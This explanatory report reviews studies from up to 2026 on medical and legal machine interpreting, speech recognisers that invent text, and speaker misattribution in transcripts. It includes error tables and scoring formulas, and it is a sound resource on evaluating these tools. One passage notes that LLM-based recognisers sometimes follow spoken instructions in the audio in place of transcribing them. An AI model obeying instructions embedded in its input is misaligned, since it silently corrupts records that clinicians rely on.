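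The measurements seem to go back to 2024. Brewster and colleagues compared professional translations of 20 standardised discharge instructions with those of Google Translate and ChatGPT-4. Gotkine (2024) reported in *Machine translations similar to professionals for Spanish, Portuguese discharge instructions* that the machines matched the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites what appears to be this result as a reason to test again. The 2024 result is good evidence about the models of that time but poor evidence about current ones, which are far more capable.

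### Tests with speech

There is less evidence on spoken interpreting in clinics, but two studies from 2026 directly compared an app with human interpreters. Singh and colleagues tested LingualAI on three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations, with 18 lines for the clinician and 15 for the patient. Nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of the app and of two certified interpreters on a scale of 1 to 5. For the clinician's lines, which went from English into Spanish, the interpreters averaged 4.77 for adequacy and the app 4.71. For clarity, the interpreters averaged 4.87 and the app 4.27. Over both directions, the widest gap was in how fluent the speech sounded, with the interpreters at 4.86 and the app at 3.72.

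So the app mostly conveyed the meaning but sounded bad. This is safer than fluent but wrong output, which people find hardest to catch, although patients may trust the app less than its accuracy warrants.

The adequacy scores can't rule out rare dangerous errors. A system that got one line in 50 badly wrong would still have about an even chance of getting through 33 lines without such an error, and native speakers read these lines aloud from a script. The clinicians also agreed with each other only modestly, and the app's developers belong to the institution that tested it. However, the raters could probably recognise the app's synthetic voice, which may have lowered its scores. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier test of three commercial apps, none of which was found suitable for safe two-way conversation with patients.

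Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, used messier material from recordings of real appointments. The 14 passages averaged 78.5 words and included "um", "ah" and sentences that change direction halfway. In early 2026, an investigator read them aloud to Google Translate, while an interpreter for each of six languages worked from the original recordings. Other translators translated the results back into English, and a clinician who didn't know whether the app or an interpreter had produced each translation judged whether any errors mattered.

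| Language | Google Translate: passages with a clinically significant error | Interpreter: passages with one |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All | 28 of 84 (33%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |

The 33% is a rate per passage, whereas Khoong and colleagues found harmful errors in 2% and 8% of sentences, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Google Translate has since become worse. A passage of this length has roughly five sentences. If errors were independent, the app's 14% for Spanish and Vietnamese together would be about 3% per sentence, and its 43% for the other four languages would be about 11%. These rough conversions put the spoken results close to the older written ones.

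One translation in the study turned "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" into "If you don't have a headache every morning." The original tells a patient to take a preventive medicine daily, but the translation could lead her to skip it on the days she needs it. The paper doesn't specify whether the app or an interpreter made the error. In either case, a patient hearing it would have had little reason to object.

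The difference between the app and the interpreters is too large to be chance, but the figures for single languages are very uncertain. Two errors in 14 passages are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%. One researcher checked the app's passages and another checked the interpreters', and the clinician saw only the passages they had marked as wrong. If one researcher was stricter, that would have affected the comparison. The two had agreed well on a trial set of 20 passages, so a difference in strictness probably doesn't explain a gap of 28 to four.

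### How good are the humans?

The Amharic interpreter made three of the interpreters' four significant errors and did hardly better than the app. The interpreters had taken recognised four-week courses and worked in local clinics, but none held national certification. An average for "human interpreters" therefore hides a good deal about the individual interpreter's performance and qualifications. Feinberg and colleagues cite older research showing that errors with clinical consequences are more frequent when a relative or an untrained member of staff interprets. A 2003 study by Flores and colleagues is part of this literature. For many patients, an untrained interpreter is the realistic alternative to an app, but neither of the 2026 studies tested untrained interpreters.

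Ding's study best shows how human and machine errors differ. The 26 interpreters (14 professionals and 12 advanced students) worked simultaneously from English into Chinese. They had no time to prepare, but had a live transcript for half of the material. The five systems received the same audio in February 2026. Ding and a second rater divided each extract of about seven minutes into roughly 25 key messages. A major error distorted or lost a key message, and five minor errors counted as one major error.

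On two extracts from a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, the best system scored higher than 22 and 21 of the 26 people. On two extracts from an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the same system beat only three and six. A different system did best on the second interview extract, beating ten. Two of the five products did worse than every human on all four extracts, so quality varies widely even among machine interpreting products on sale at the same time.

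The systems and the interpreters made different kinds of mistakes, which the totals don't show. On one extract of the speech, the best system seriously distorted the meaning four times but left out no minor details. The eight strongest interpreters averaged about one serious distortion and ten small omissions, often items in a list. On the first interview extract, the five systems averaged 12.8 serious distortions and 0.8 major omissions, while the interpreters averaged 4.0 and 3.1. The interpreters therefore omitted or seriously distorted about seven of the 25 key messages, and the average system about half of them.

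Ding argues that an omitted detail leaves the listener with less information, while a distortion gives her wrong information and no sign that it is wrong. This is an inference, since nobody tested what listeners understood, and it fits the strongest interpreters better than the rest. The eight weakest averaged nine major omissions on the same extract of the speech, and missing a third of the key messages can harm a listener even if the rest is accurate.

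Some of the machine errors were odd enough for an audience to notice. When Amodei said that a "march" of progress had been constant, four of the five systems, but none of the interpreters, translated it as the month of March. When a guest said "thank you for having me" and the host replied "Not at all," one system ran the two turns together and produced Chinese thanking the host for not making the guest attend in person. But an audience could easily believe another system's error, because it involved an AI company. The system recognised "engineering leads" as "engineering leaks", and its translation described a leak of engineering information inside Anthropic.

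Ding used only one speech and one interview, and the interview was also faster and had more than one speaker, so the comparison can't show that spontaneity itself caused the worse results. Both recordings had clean sound and native speakers with standard accents, which probably made the systems look more accurate than they would in ordinary use, but newer systems have come out since and may do better. The finding that seems most likely to last is that a system can do well on a speech and badly in conversation, so a demonstration with a prepared text is a poor guide to how it will do in a consultation.

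### When the error reached the police

These studies measured errors that could cause harm, not harm itself. Evidence of what happens after such errors comes mostly from individual cases. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on a professional interpreter's blog, describes several. The author has a stake in the subject, but two of the cases led to court rulings.

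In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a picture on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "Good morning." Facebook's automatic translation rendered it in Hebrew as "attack them." Attackers had used bulldozers before, and Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. According to rpstranslations, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption first. The police released him after the mistake was discovered. Someone who knew Arabic could have found it in seconds, but nobody checked the translation because the picture made it believable.

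The Kansas case is closer to an ordinary conversation. In September 2017, a state trooper who had stopped a driver with little English used Google Translate to ask, "Can I search the car?" It produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which means something more like "Can I look for the car?" The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. Professional interpreters later examined the exchange, and one testified that the translation did not adequately convey the question. In June 2018, a federal court ruled that the driver had not clearly consented and excluded the evidence.

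"Yes" was a sensible answer to either question, so the trooper had no reason to suspect an error. The driver may have guessed what the trooper wanted, since the car was right there. But the court had to decide whether he had given clear and voluntary consent, and a translation that people have to guess at is a poor basis for that. In this case the error hurt the prosecution, which had relied on the app.

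In a Pennsylvania case, there were clear signs at the time that the translation app was failing. In December 2018, a trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver communicated by passing a phone back and forth. The app left some long answers untranslated and turned another into nonsense about "a bear for the girl." The trooper continued, got what he took to be consent, and searched the luggage and the car. He had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle but didn't use them. A court excluded the evidence, and an appeals court upheld that decision in December 2021.

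In February 2025, an automatic subtitle service at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, caused a diplomatic embarrassment by mistranslating the name of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. NHK discontinued the service. Errors like this are more likely to be noticed in a broadcast than in a private conversation, because some viewers know both languages.

None of these cases helps us estimate how often such errors happen. The two American cases surfaced because the defence had a strong reason to challenge the translation and enough of the conversation survived for interpreters and judges to examine. A patient who takes a medicine wrongly after a clinic visit usually has no recording of the conversation and may never suspect the app.

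## What do automatic transcripts get wrong or invent?

Most commercial machine interpreters first turn speech into text, and captions and ambient scribes depend on the same step. Speech recognisers get words wrong, and some also produce whole sentences when nobody is speaking. A reader who didn't hear the speech may have no way to tell which sentences were made up.

### From sound to text

Much of the evidence concerns Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that anyone can download. Its encoder turns up to 30 seconds of audio into a numerical description of the sounds. Its decoder then produces the transcript one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of a word. At each step it estimates which piece is likely to come next, given the sounds and the text so far. The probability of a whole transcript y₁, y₂, …, y_N for audio x is the product of these estimates:

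P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_N | y₁, …, y_N₋₁, x)

The earlier text helps the model fill in unclear words. If a cough covers the end of "Take two tablets with a glass of", "water" is a good guess. But when the audio contains no speech, the next word depends almost entirely on the patterns of written language. The decoder stops only when an end marker is the most likely next piece, and Zolkepli (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that stopping is what Whisper does worst. In *Whisper*, Hugging Face's documentation page for the model, OpenAI explains that Whisper invents text because it mixes predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. OpenAI trained it on recordings and transcripts from the internet, which probably explains why "Thank you for watching" is a typical invention.

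An older design, called CTC, cuts the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second and assigns each slice a fragment of text or a blank, without using its earlier output. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled the last layer of a CTC recogniser's encoder. Most of the output was garble, such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter". A transducer, a related design that does use its earlier output, mostly got stuck repeating itself. None of the 354 classified outputs was a fluent fabrication.

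Recording in a noisy room is different from disabling a layer, though. When Sayed and colleagues gave the intact transducer damaged audio, it turned "things about birds that still look like a dinosaur" into "things about her that look like a diamond sword". Such errors were rare, but the older designs can make them too.

Many recent recognisers attach an audio encoder to a large language model, which is much better at predicting what people are likely to say. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, warn that training the two together can make the encoder rely on linguistic shortcuts at the expense of the sound. These recognisers also fail in new ways, such as translating speech unasked, following instructions heard in the audio, and deleting large parts of what someone said (*Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination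 Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, 2026). A doctor who dictates "summarise the last visit" could, in principle, get a summary instead of those words.

### The 2023 tests of Whisper

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. It used interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and were longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand.

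Researchers confirmed that Whisper invented text in 187 audio segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because their method missed any invention that was the same in both transcripts of a segment. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers judged harmful, such as violence, a made-up relationship or health condition, or a false appeal to authority. When one speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added that someone "killed a number of people". When another said that a girl had called her dad to rescue a cat from a tree, Whisper added "That's my daughter," which a reader would have no reason to doubt.

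In one study, Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from a comparison group. Pauses and other non-vocal stretches made up 41% of the audio from people with aphasia and 15% of the audio from the comparison group. These stretches were only modestly linked to invented text. In the study's statistical model, increasing the non-vocal share from 15% to 41% raises the odds of an invention by about 28%, other things being equal.

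The 1.4% rate is per segment, and the segments averaged only ten seconds. If inventions were independent, a ten-minute conversation would have about a 57% chance of containing at least one, and an hour-long one would almost certainly contain one. This helps to explain the much higher figures that Burke and Schellmann (2024) collected for the Associated Press in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*. For example, a researcher studying public meetings told them he had found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected.

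By December 2023, after an update, Whisper still invented text in only 12 of the 187 segments. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text when they ran the same segments through five other companies' services, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, and other services might fail on different ones. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by much of the same team, used a fuller set of recordings and again found invented text only in Whisper's output. But the audit's transcripts date from October 2023.

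### Newer recognisers

More recent tests show that other companies' recognisers invent text too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia recognisers on earnings calls. They selected the segments on which the recognisers disagreed most. Paid annotators then marked any text that matched nothing in the audio. All seven recognisers invented text, including Nvidia's Parakeet, which is a transducer.

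Because of how the segments were selected, these rates are far higher than a typical user would see, but the counts still give a rough minimum for the whole collection. Depending on the recogniser, annotators marked invented or wrongly repeated text in 772 to 1,518 segments. That is 1.3% to 2.6% of the collection's 57,390 segments, even if the rest had no such errors. Many of the errors were stray words such as "okay". But even for the recognisers whose inventions were mostly minor, a language model rated more than a quarter of them as severe distortions of the meaning.

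In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) tested two models that combine speech with a large language model. Both rarely invented text for parliamentary speeches but often did for phone calls. The researchers labelled hallucinations with an automatic formula tuned on parliamentary speech, so some of the phone-call "hallucinations" may be short phrases that the model misheard rather than invented.

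*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that several strong recognisers produced text for at least a quarter of files containing noise but no speech. General-purpose assistants can also invent speech. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked what the speaker said in a recording without intelligible speech, and it answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." The question implied that there was a speaker, which may have encouraged the answer, and newer models may do better.

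| Audio | Recogniser | Recordings with invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room noise, no speech | Whisper large-v3 | 62% | Zolkepli |
| Other sounds, no speech | Whisper large-v3 | 90% | Zolkepli |
| Noise, no speech | Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR | 25% each | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Difficult parts of earnings calls | Seven recognisers | 21% to 44% | Barański and colleagues |
| English phone calls | Voxtral-3B and Qwen-2-Audio | 16% and 21% | Waldendorf and colleagues |
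| English parliamentary speeches | Voxtral-3B and Qwen-2-Audio | 1% each | Waldendorf and colleagues |

These percentages can't be used to rank the recognisers, because the tests used different audio and different definitions of invented text. Even for one model, the results depend heavily on the sounds tested. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Zolkepli's figure for room noise rises from 62% to 100% if a lone full stop counts as invented text.

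Ordinary benchmarks can miss invented text because their makers usually cut the recordings down to the parts with speech. Zolkepli searched several collections for runaway repetition and for words transcribed where a detector found no voice. These failures appeared in 54.7% of clips from noisy YouTube videos, 2.9% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, and 0.01% of clips of carefully prepared read speech. A clinic recording with a humming air conditioner and a patient who pauses to think is probably more like the meetings than the read speech.

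### Fixes that delete real speech

Developers can put a voice detector in front of the recogniser so that it never receives silence, or remove known invented phrases afterwards. Removing phrases works better than you might expect because recognisers often repeat the same inventions. In the earnings calls, each recogniser's ten most common inventions made up 55% of its total on average. But a filter that removes every "thank you" also removes those that speakers actually said.

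Others change the recogniser itself. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that further training cut inventions on non-speech audio by over 80% without reducing accuracy on speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the encoder's internal signals while it ran. This reduced Whisper large-v3's rate of inventions from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy.

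Zolkepli shows that adding recordings without speech to a model's training can make it less likely to write anything at all. A Malay version of Whisper trained this way produced words for only 9% of non-speech sounds. But it also recovered just 41% of phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 70% for a standard Whisper model, and produced nothing for 58% of clips of repeated speech. This may leave readers without the audio worse off, since omissions are usually harder to notice than invented words.

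Zolkepli's remedy was to add clips in which a voice actually says the commonly invented phrases. In 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether these clips were added, the clips reduced inventions on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and increased the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model produced words for only one of the 42 clips of room noise, but it still did so 48% of the time on real recordings without a voice.

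### What an average error rate hides

An invented sentence counts as several errors in the word error rate (WER), but a wrong drug name counts as only one. Behling (2026) points out in *MedWER* that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another. A 1,500-word consultation with a WER of 5% has about 75 errors, and the WER doesn't show whether they affected "um" and "well" or turned "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty".

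Clinicians assessed the clinical impact of transcription errors for *WER is Unaware* (2025). In one case, a patient answering questions about breathing difficulties said "not throat", and the recogniser wrote "not so". The clinicians rated the impact as significant because the transcript no longer ruled out the symptom. However, the word error rate (WER) was only 12%, and the transcript scored as nearly perfect on measures designed to compare meaning. In another case, "sitting" replaced "feeling", which did no harm in context but worsened the transcript's scores on the standard measures.

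Researchers have proposed more specific measures. Behling's measure calculates WER only for a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. *Beyond WER* (2026) measures the share of consultations in which a medical term changes from absent to present or the reverse, as when "no fever" becomes "fever". The two measures complement each other, because a list of drugs and symptoms would not catch a lost "no". But neither is designed to catch a wrong dose, date or surname.

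Names, including drug names, are probably especially prone to error because they are rare, and a decoder that favours likely words may replace them with more common ones. Using a language model to clean up the transcript can correct errors or introduce new ones. In *AI_LectureNote* (2026), a pilot with Korean-English medical lectures, clean-up corrected "annihilation" to "inhalation". But it also changed the prevention of hypokalemia (too little potassium) to the prevention of hyperkalemia (too much), and added ibuprofen to a discussion that had not mentioned it. The "hyperkalemia" error is harder to notice than "annihilation" because the word looks normal in a medical text.

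Even the average depends on how evaluators treat stutters and repetitions. Mei and colleagues found that Whisper beat Amazon's service on speech from people with aphasia when they left these in the text, but that Amazon's did better when they removed them.

### Whose speech produces the most errors

Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, compared transcripts of Black and White patients talking with nurses in home care. The commentary *Beyond Time Saved* reports that all four recognisers did significantly worse for Black patients, with the largest gaps in emotional and social language. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* gives the median word error rate for Amazon's general service as 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. Both rates are high, but a nurse relying on the transcript would lose more of what Black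 patients said, including how they felt. *Beyond Time Saved* attributes the gap to training data with too little dialect variety.

Mei and colleagues found a smaller gap, with a WER about five percentage points higher for African American speakers than for White speakers after adjusting for aphasia, education, background noise and pauses. They used structured interviews rather than conversations in patients' homes, which could explain some of the difference between the two studies. Both studies tested systems that are now old, so the size of the current gap is uncertain.

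For aphasia, all six services that Mei and colleagues tested had a WER 6 to 10 points higher than for the comparison group. The average conceals a wide range:

| Speakers | Average WER across six services |
|---|---|
| No aphasia | 7% |
| Anomic aphasia (mild, fluent) | 12% |
| Conduction aphasia | 16% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 18% |
| Broca's aphasia | 22% |
| Global aphasia (most severe) | 31% |

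Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, although only 12 people had global aphasia. The team confirmed 56 cases in which Whisper invented text, and 53 of them involved speech from people with aphasia. A ranking based on typical speakers could therefore badly mislead someone choosing a service for a stroke clinic.

The evidence on accent is less consistent. On accented but clean recordings, Sayed and colleagues' two recognisers had average WERs of 5.7% and 7.2%, no worse than on their standard test recordings. But the accented recordings used different sentences, which may have been easier.

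Differences between languages are larger. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 58 languages, counting wrong characters instead of wrong words because some languages don't put spaces between words. The error rate was 7.5% for the typical language, but 23 of the 58 had rates of 15% or more, and a few very high rates raised the average to 30.5%. Adapting a model to one language can also make it worse at others. One model adapted to Malay matched Whisper large-v3 in English but had an error rate below 15% in only two of the 58 languages.

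### Reading captions without hearing the speech

Burke and Schellmann quote Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs the Technology Access Program at Gallaudet University. He says that deaf and hard-of-hearing people cannot identify fabrications "hidden amongst all this other text". This is an expert's judgment rather than an experimental result, but it is hard to see how they could spot an invention that fits the topic. *Calm-Whisper*, by contrast, says that reviewers can usually recognise inventions in speech and filter them out. They may recognise a thank-you to viewers in the middle of a fairy tale, but not a plausible line like "That's my daughter," and someone following captions has no time to review them.

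Deaf readers may struggle to spot invented text in live captions by checking whether anyone's lips are moving. Captions normally lag behind the speech, so accurate text also often appears after the speaker has stopped, and a reader can't watch the speaker's face while reading.

Even short inventions may do real damage in live captions. All seven recognisers that Barański and colleagues tested inserted "okay" and "yeah" where nobody had said them, and six inserted "yes". A stray "yes" matters little in a transcript of an earnings call. But if a deaf doctor asks a patient whether he has taken his tablets and he only clears his throat, a caption reading "yes" gives her a false answer. Participants in the video calls that Čechovič and colleagues recorded complained of this kind of error.

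It is less clear how often this happens in commercial live captions. Whisper can't transcribe in real time without additional software, and Sayed and colleagues say that CTC recognisers and transducers dominate commercial use. Zolkepli calls Whisper the default and cites about 4.6 million downloads a month. Both claims can be true, because download figures don't include the recognisers that large companies run on their own servers.

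### Reading a transcript without the recording

A police officer or judge may read a transcript months after the conversation, when nobody remembers the exact words. Koenecke and colleagues warn that an invented claim in the transcript of a trial or a prison phone call could influence a decision about someone's freedom. They describe a risk rather than a documented case, but the killing added to the umbrella story shows what such a claim could look like. The person quoted might deny having said it, but without the audio they would have only their word against an official-looking document.

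Transcripts can mislead readers even when every word in them is real. Most of the services Mei and colleagues examined removed unfinished words by default, and some also removed "um" or repetitions. All six people with aphasia who gave a preference wanted the most cleaned-up version, because it best reflected what they had meant to say. That version seems right for a message or a meeting record. In a police interview, however, hesitation or a false start may indicate how certain the person was, so the court would need the original sounds.

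Someone who has the recording can settle a dispute over the transcript by listening, if the speech is audible. The annotators of the earnings calls could replay the audio but still marked 14% of examples as inaudible. They also found frequent mistakes in the reference transcripts that came with the recordings.

A recording also lets an organisation check a transcript without listening to everything. It can run the audio through the same recogniser twice, as Koenecke and colleagues did, and look at the passages that differ. It can also compare different recognisers, which is how Barański and colleagues chose their segments. Neither check catches every invention, because the same one may recur on a second run, and different recognisers tend to invent many of the same phrases. An organisation can also transcribe old recordings again when a better model comes out, which would have removed most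 of the inventions found in early 2023.

None of this is possible once the audio has been deleted. In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported that Nabla, whose ambient scribe used a version of Whisper, erased the recordings for "data safety reasons". The company estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million medical visits. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve the notes, but they could check them only against their own memory of the visit.

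Keeping audio also creates a privacy risk, because a stolen recording could reveal much more than a short note. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, refused to let her child's health network share audio of a visit with outside companies. Keeping the audio for only a few weeks, under the clinic's control, would limit that risk and still give the clinician and the patient time to challenge the note, though it wouldn't help with an error found a year later.

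## How do transcripts attribute words to the wrong speaker?

A transcript can get every word right and still mislead by crediting a sentence to the wrong person. Suppose a man goes with his wife to her appointment and mentions, "I get dizzy when I stand up." If the transcript puts that sentence under her name, "I" refers to her instead of him, and her doctor may try to explain a symptom she never reported.

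### From voices to names

Diarization software starts by detecting which parts of a recording contain speech. It cuts the speech into short segments, ideally with one speaker in each, and a neural network turns each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Two segments from the same person should have similar embeddings. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between embeddings a and b, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

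similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The software then clusters the segments, which means grouping those that sound alike, and gives each group a label such as "Speaker 1".

In many products, a speech recogniser also transcribes the whole recording and notes when each word begins and ends. The software matches those times to the diarizer's record of who spoke when, and assigns each word to the person marked as speaking at that moment. A small timing error can therefore put a word under the wrong speaker. If a doctor asks, "Are you still taking the warfarin?" and the patient says "no" at 12.4 seconds, but the diarizer puts the change of speaker at 12.7 seconds, the transcript attributes the "no" to the doctor.

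To link a group of segments to a known person, the system compares the voice with stored voiceprints, which are embeddings from earlier recordings. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) describes ThyVoice, which reuses an existing identity if the similarity is at least 0.5 and can otherwise create a new one. A lower threshold would merge different people more often, and a higher one would more often split one person into several.

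Some systems diarize first and then transcribe each person's speech separately, which can cut off words at the edges of segments. Others use a single model that writes the words and the speaker labels together.

When everyone joins a video meeting from their own device, the service receives each voice separately and can avoid most of the work of telling speakers apart. But when three colleagues share a laptop, or a doctor puts a phone on the desk between herself and the patient, the software has to separate the voices in a single recording.

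### Where attribution fails

*MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 32.7 hours of conversation, including meetings, podcasts and dinner parties, mostly in Chinese and English. It assessed errors in the words separately from errors in the speaker labels.

| Condition | Errors in the words | Errors in the speaker labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other people talk during at least half of the utterance | 27 to 39 percentage points higher | 4 to 19 points higher |
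| The speaker changes within half a second | No significant change | 1.5 to 4.2 points higher |
| Two voices sound alike | Not reported | More confusion in all seven systems |
| More people take part | Not reported | Significantly more errors in four of six systems |
| The sound is poor | More errors in all seven systems | No consistent effect |

When people talked over each other, the systems assigned 71% to 93% of the overlapping speech to at least one person, but only 31% to 63% to the right person. The output format is part of the problem. Vispute and colleagues point out that several commercial services give each word exactly one speaker, so their transcripts can't show that two people were talking at once.

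Short replies are hard to attribute because they contain so little of the speaker's voice. When He and colleagues measured how alike two speakers sounded, they used only segments longer than two seconds. A "no" lasts a fraction of that. A short reply is also next to a change of speaker, where labels are least reliable.

*Exploiting Large Language Models for Diagnosing Autism Associated Language Disorders* (2025) prints part of an assessment interview with a human's speaker labels beside Google's. Google's version shortened the examiner's "That's cool" to "Cool" and attributed it to the person being assessed. It attributed that person's whole answer about meeting a friend in a maths class to the examiner. It also seems to have turned "Oh, and then there's Carrie" into "Uh, and the miscarriage," which it attributed to the examiner as well.

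Similar voices had a modest effect (correlations of 0.25 to 0.32), but it appeared even when speakers didn't talk over each other. A transcription system may therefore have trouble telling apart a mother and daughter at the same appointment, even if they take turns speaking.

### Two ways to score a transcript

The traditional measure is the diarization error rate (DER):

DER = (missed speech + false speech + confused speech) / total speech time

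Missed speech is time when a person spoke but the system didn't detect it. False speech is time when the system labelled a person as speaking although they weren't adding to the conversation, for instance during silence. Confused speech is time credited to the wrong person. If a recording has 600 seconds of speech and the system misses 60, adds 12 and credits 30 to the wrong person, its diarization error rate (DER) is (60 + 12 + 30)/600, or 17%.

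Only speaker confusion puts one person's words under another's name, and the total diarization error rate (DER), which also counts missed speech, can hide it. On the office meetings that Vispute and colleagues used, the transcription service ElevenLabs had a DER of 44%, against 18% for DiariZen, the diarizer inside ThyVoice. But their confusion rates were about the same, at 5.3% for ElevenLabs and 5.7% for DiariZen. Most of the difference in DER was missed speech, partly because ElevenLabs labels words and leaves the gaps between them unlabelled. When Vispute and colleagues changed their rule for joining words into turns, ElevenLabs' DER ranged from 37% to 56%, although the transcript stayed the same.

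For someone who wants to know who said what, a better measure is the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER). It collects each speaker's words and compares them with what that person really said. Labels like "Speaker 1" are arbitrary, so the evaluator tries every way of matching labels to people and keeps the one with the fewest errors:

cpWER = min over matchings of [Σ (S + D + I)] / N

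The letters mean the same as in the WER formula, but evaluators count the errors for each speaker and add them up. If the system adds a nonexistent speaker, evaluators match that speaker to an empty transcript (*Speaker Tracking*, 2026), so all of that speaker's words count as insertions.

Suppose Asha says, "The supplier called this morning. I will pay the deposit." Ben replies, "Thanks, that helps. The builders can start on Monday then." The transcript has all 20 words in the right order, but puts "I will pay the deposit" under Ben's name. WER ignores speaker labels, so it is 0%. cpWER compares each speaker's words separately, so it counts five deletions for Asha and five insertions for Ben. Those ten errors over 20 words give a cpWER of 50%.

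The cpWER is 50%, although only a quarter of the words were assigned to the wrong speaker, because each of those words counts as two errors. The score would be the same if the five words had been about the weather, so cpWER is no better than WER at showing whether an error matters.

*SoulX-Transcriber* (2026) roughly measures attribution errors by subtracting WER from cpWER. On *MS-Bench*, the difference was 17 points for the commercial service Doubao ASR 2.0 and 10 points for VibeVoice-ASR, a model that outputs words and speaker labels together. *Speaker-Reasoner* (2026) reports smaller differences for VibeVoice-ASR on two sets of Mandarin meetings, 4.0 and 5.9 points, but counts characters instead of words.

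The most accurate system in *MS-Bench* had a slightly lower cpWER than WER, 21.95% against 22.49%, but it still attributed some utterances to the wrong speaker. He and colleagues found that heavy overlap raised its share of such utterances by 10.6 points. WER treats the conversation as one sequence, so it can penalise a transcript for ordering two simultaneous sentences differently from the reference. cpWER doesn't, so the difference between the two scores can hide some or all of the attribution errors.

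Because cpWER uses the best matching, it also can't detect consistently swapped labels. An otherwise perfect transcript that calls the doctor "Patient" and the patient "Doctor" throughout would have a cpWER of 0%. Anyone testing a tool that assigns names or roles needs to check those separately.

### Recognising the same person next time

An assistant that answers "What did Ben promise last week?" has to recognise Ben in every meeting. Vispute and colleagues tested this with speaker-identified cpWER (SI-cpWER), which matches speaker labels to people once for the whole collection of recordings instead of separately for each recording.

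Suppose Asha and Ben both say ten words in each of two meetings, and the system transcribes every word correctly but labels Asha as a new speaker in the second. The cpWER is 0% for both meetings. For SI-cpWER, only one of Asha's two labels can be matched to her, so ten of her words are counted as missing and ten as a stranger's, giving 20 errors over 40 words, or 50%.

The main test used 129 office meetings in English, each with three to seven people from a group of 12 speakers. About 30% of the speech overlapped. Each system received audio from one microphone that wasn't close to any speaker. Vispute and colleagues tested the systems on the original audio and again with added room noise, muffled speech and sounds such as typing. They also used recordings of two dinner parties with four guests each, cut into pieces of about five minutes. The figures are percentages, and lower is better.

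| System | Office, original sound | Office, added noise | Dinner parties | Mean SI-cpWER | Mean cpWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThyVoice | 34.89 | 51.27 | 55.24 | 47.13 | 46.90 |
| ElevenLabs | 36.13 | 53.89 | 74.22 | 54.75 | 40.47 |
| SE-DiCoW | 32.24 | 49.54 | 83.88 | 55.22 | 41.87 |
| PyannoteAI | 44.80 | 69.35 | 65.30 | 59.82 | 49.55 |
| AssemblyAI | 48.26 | 58.30 | 77.41 | 61.32 | 50.79 |
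| WhisperX | 50.44 | 65.25 | 86.13 | 67.27 | 59.21 |
| OpenAI | 61.09 | 76.01 | 80.47 | 72.52 | 60.84 |
| Deepgram | 58.71 | 79.16 | 90.03 | 75.97 | 72.70 |

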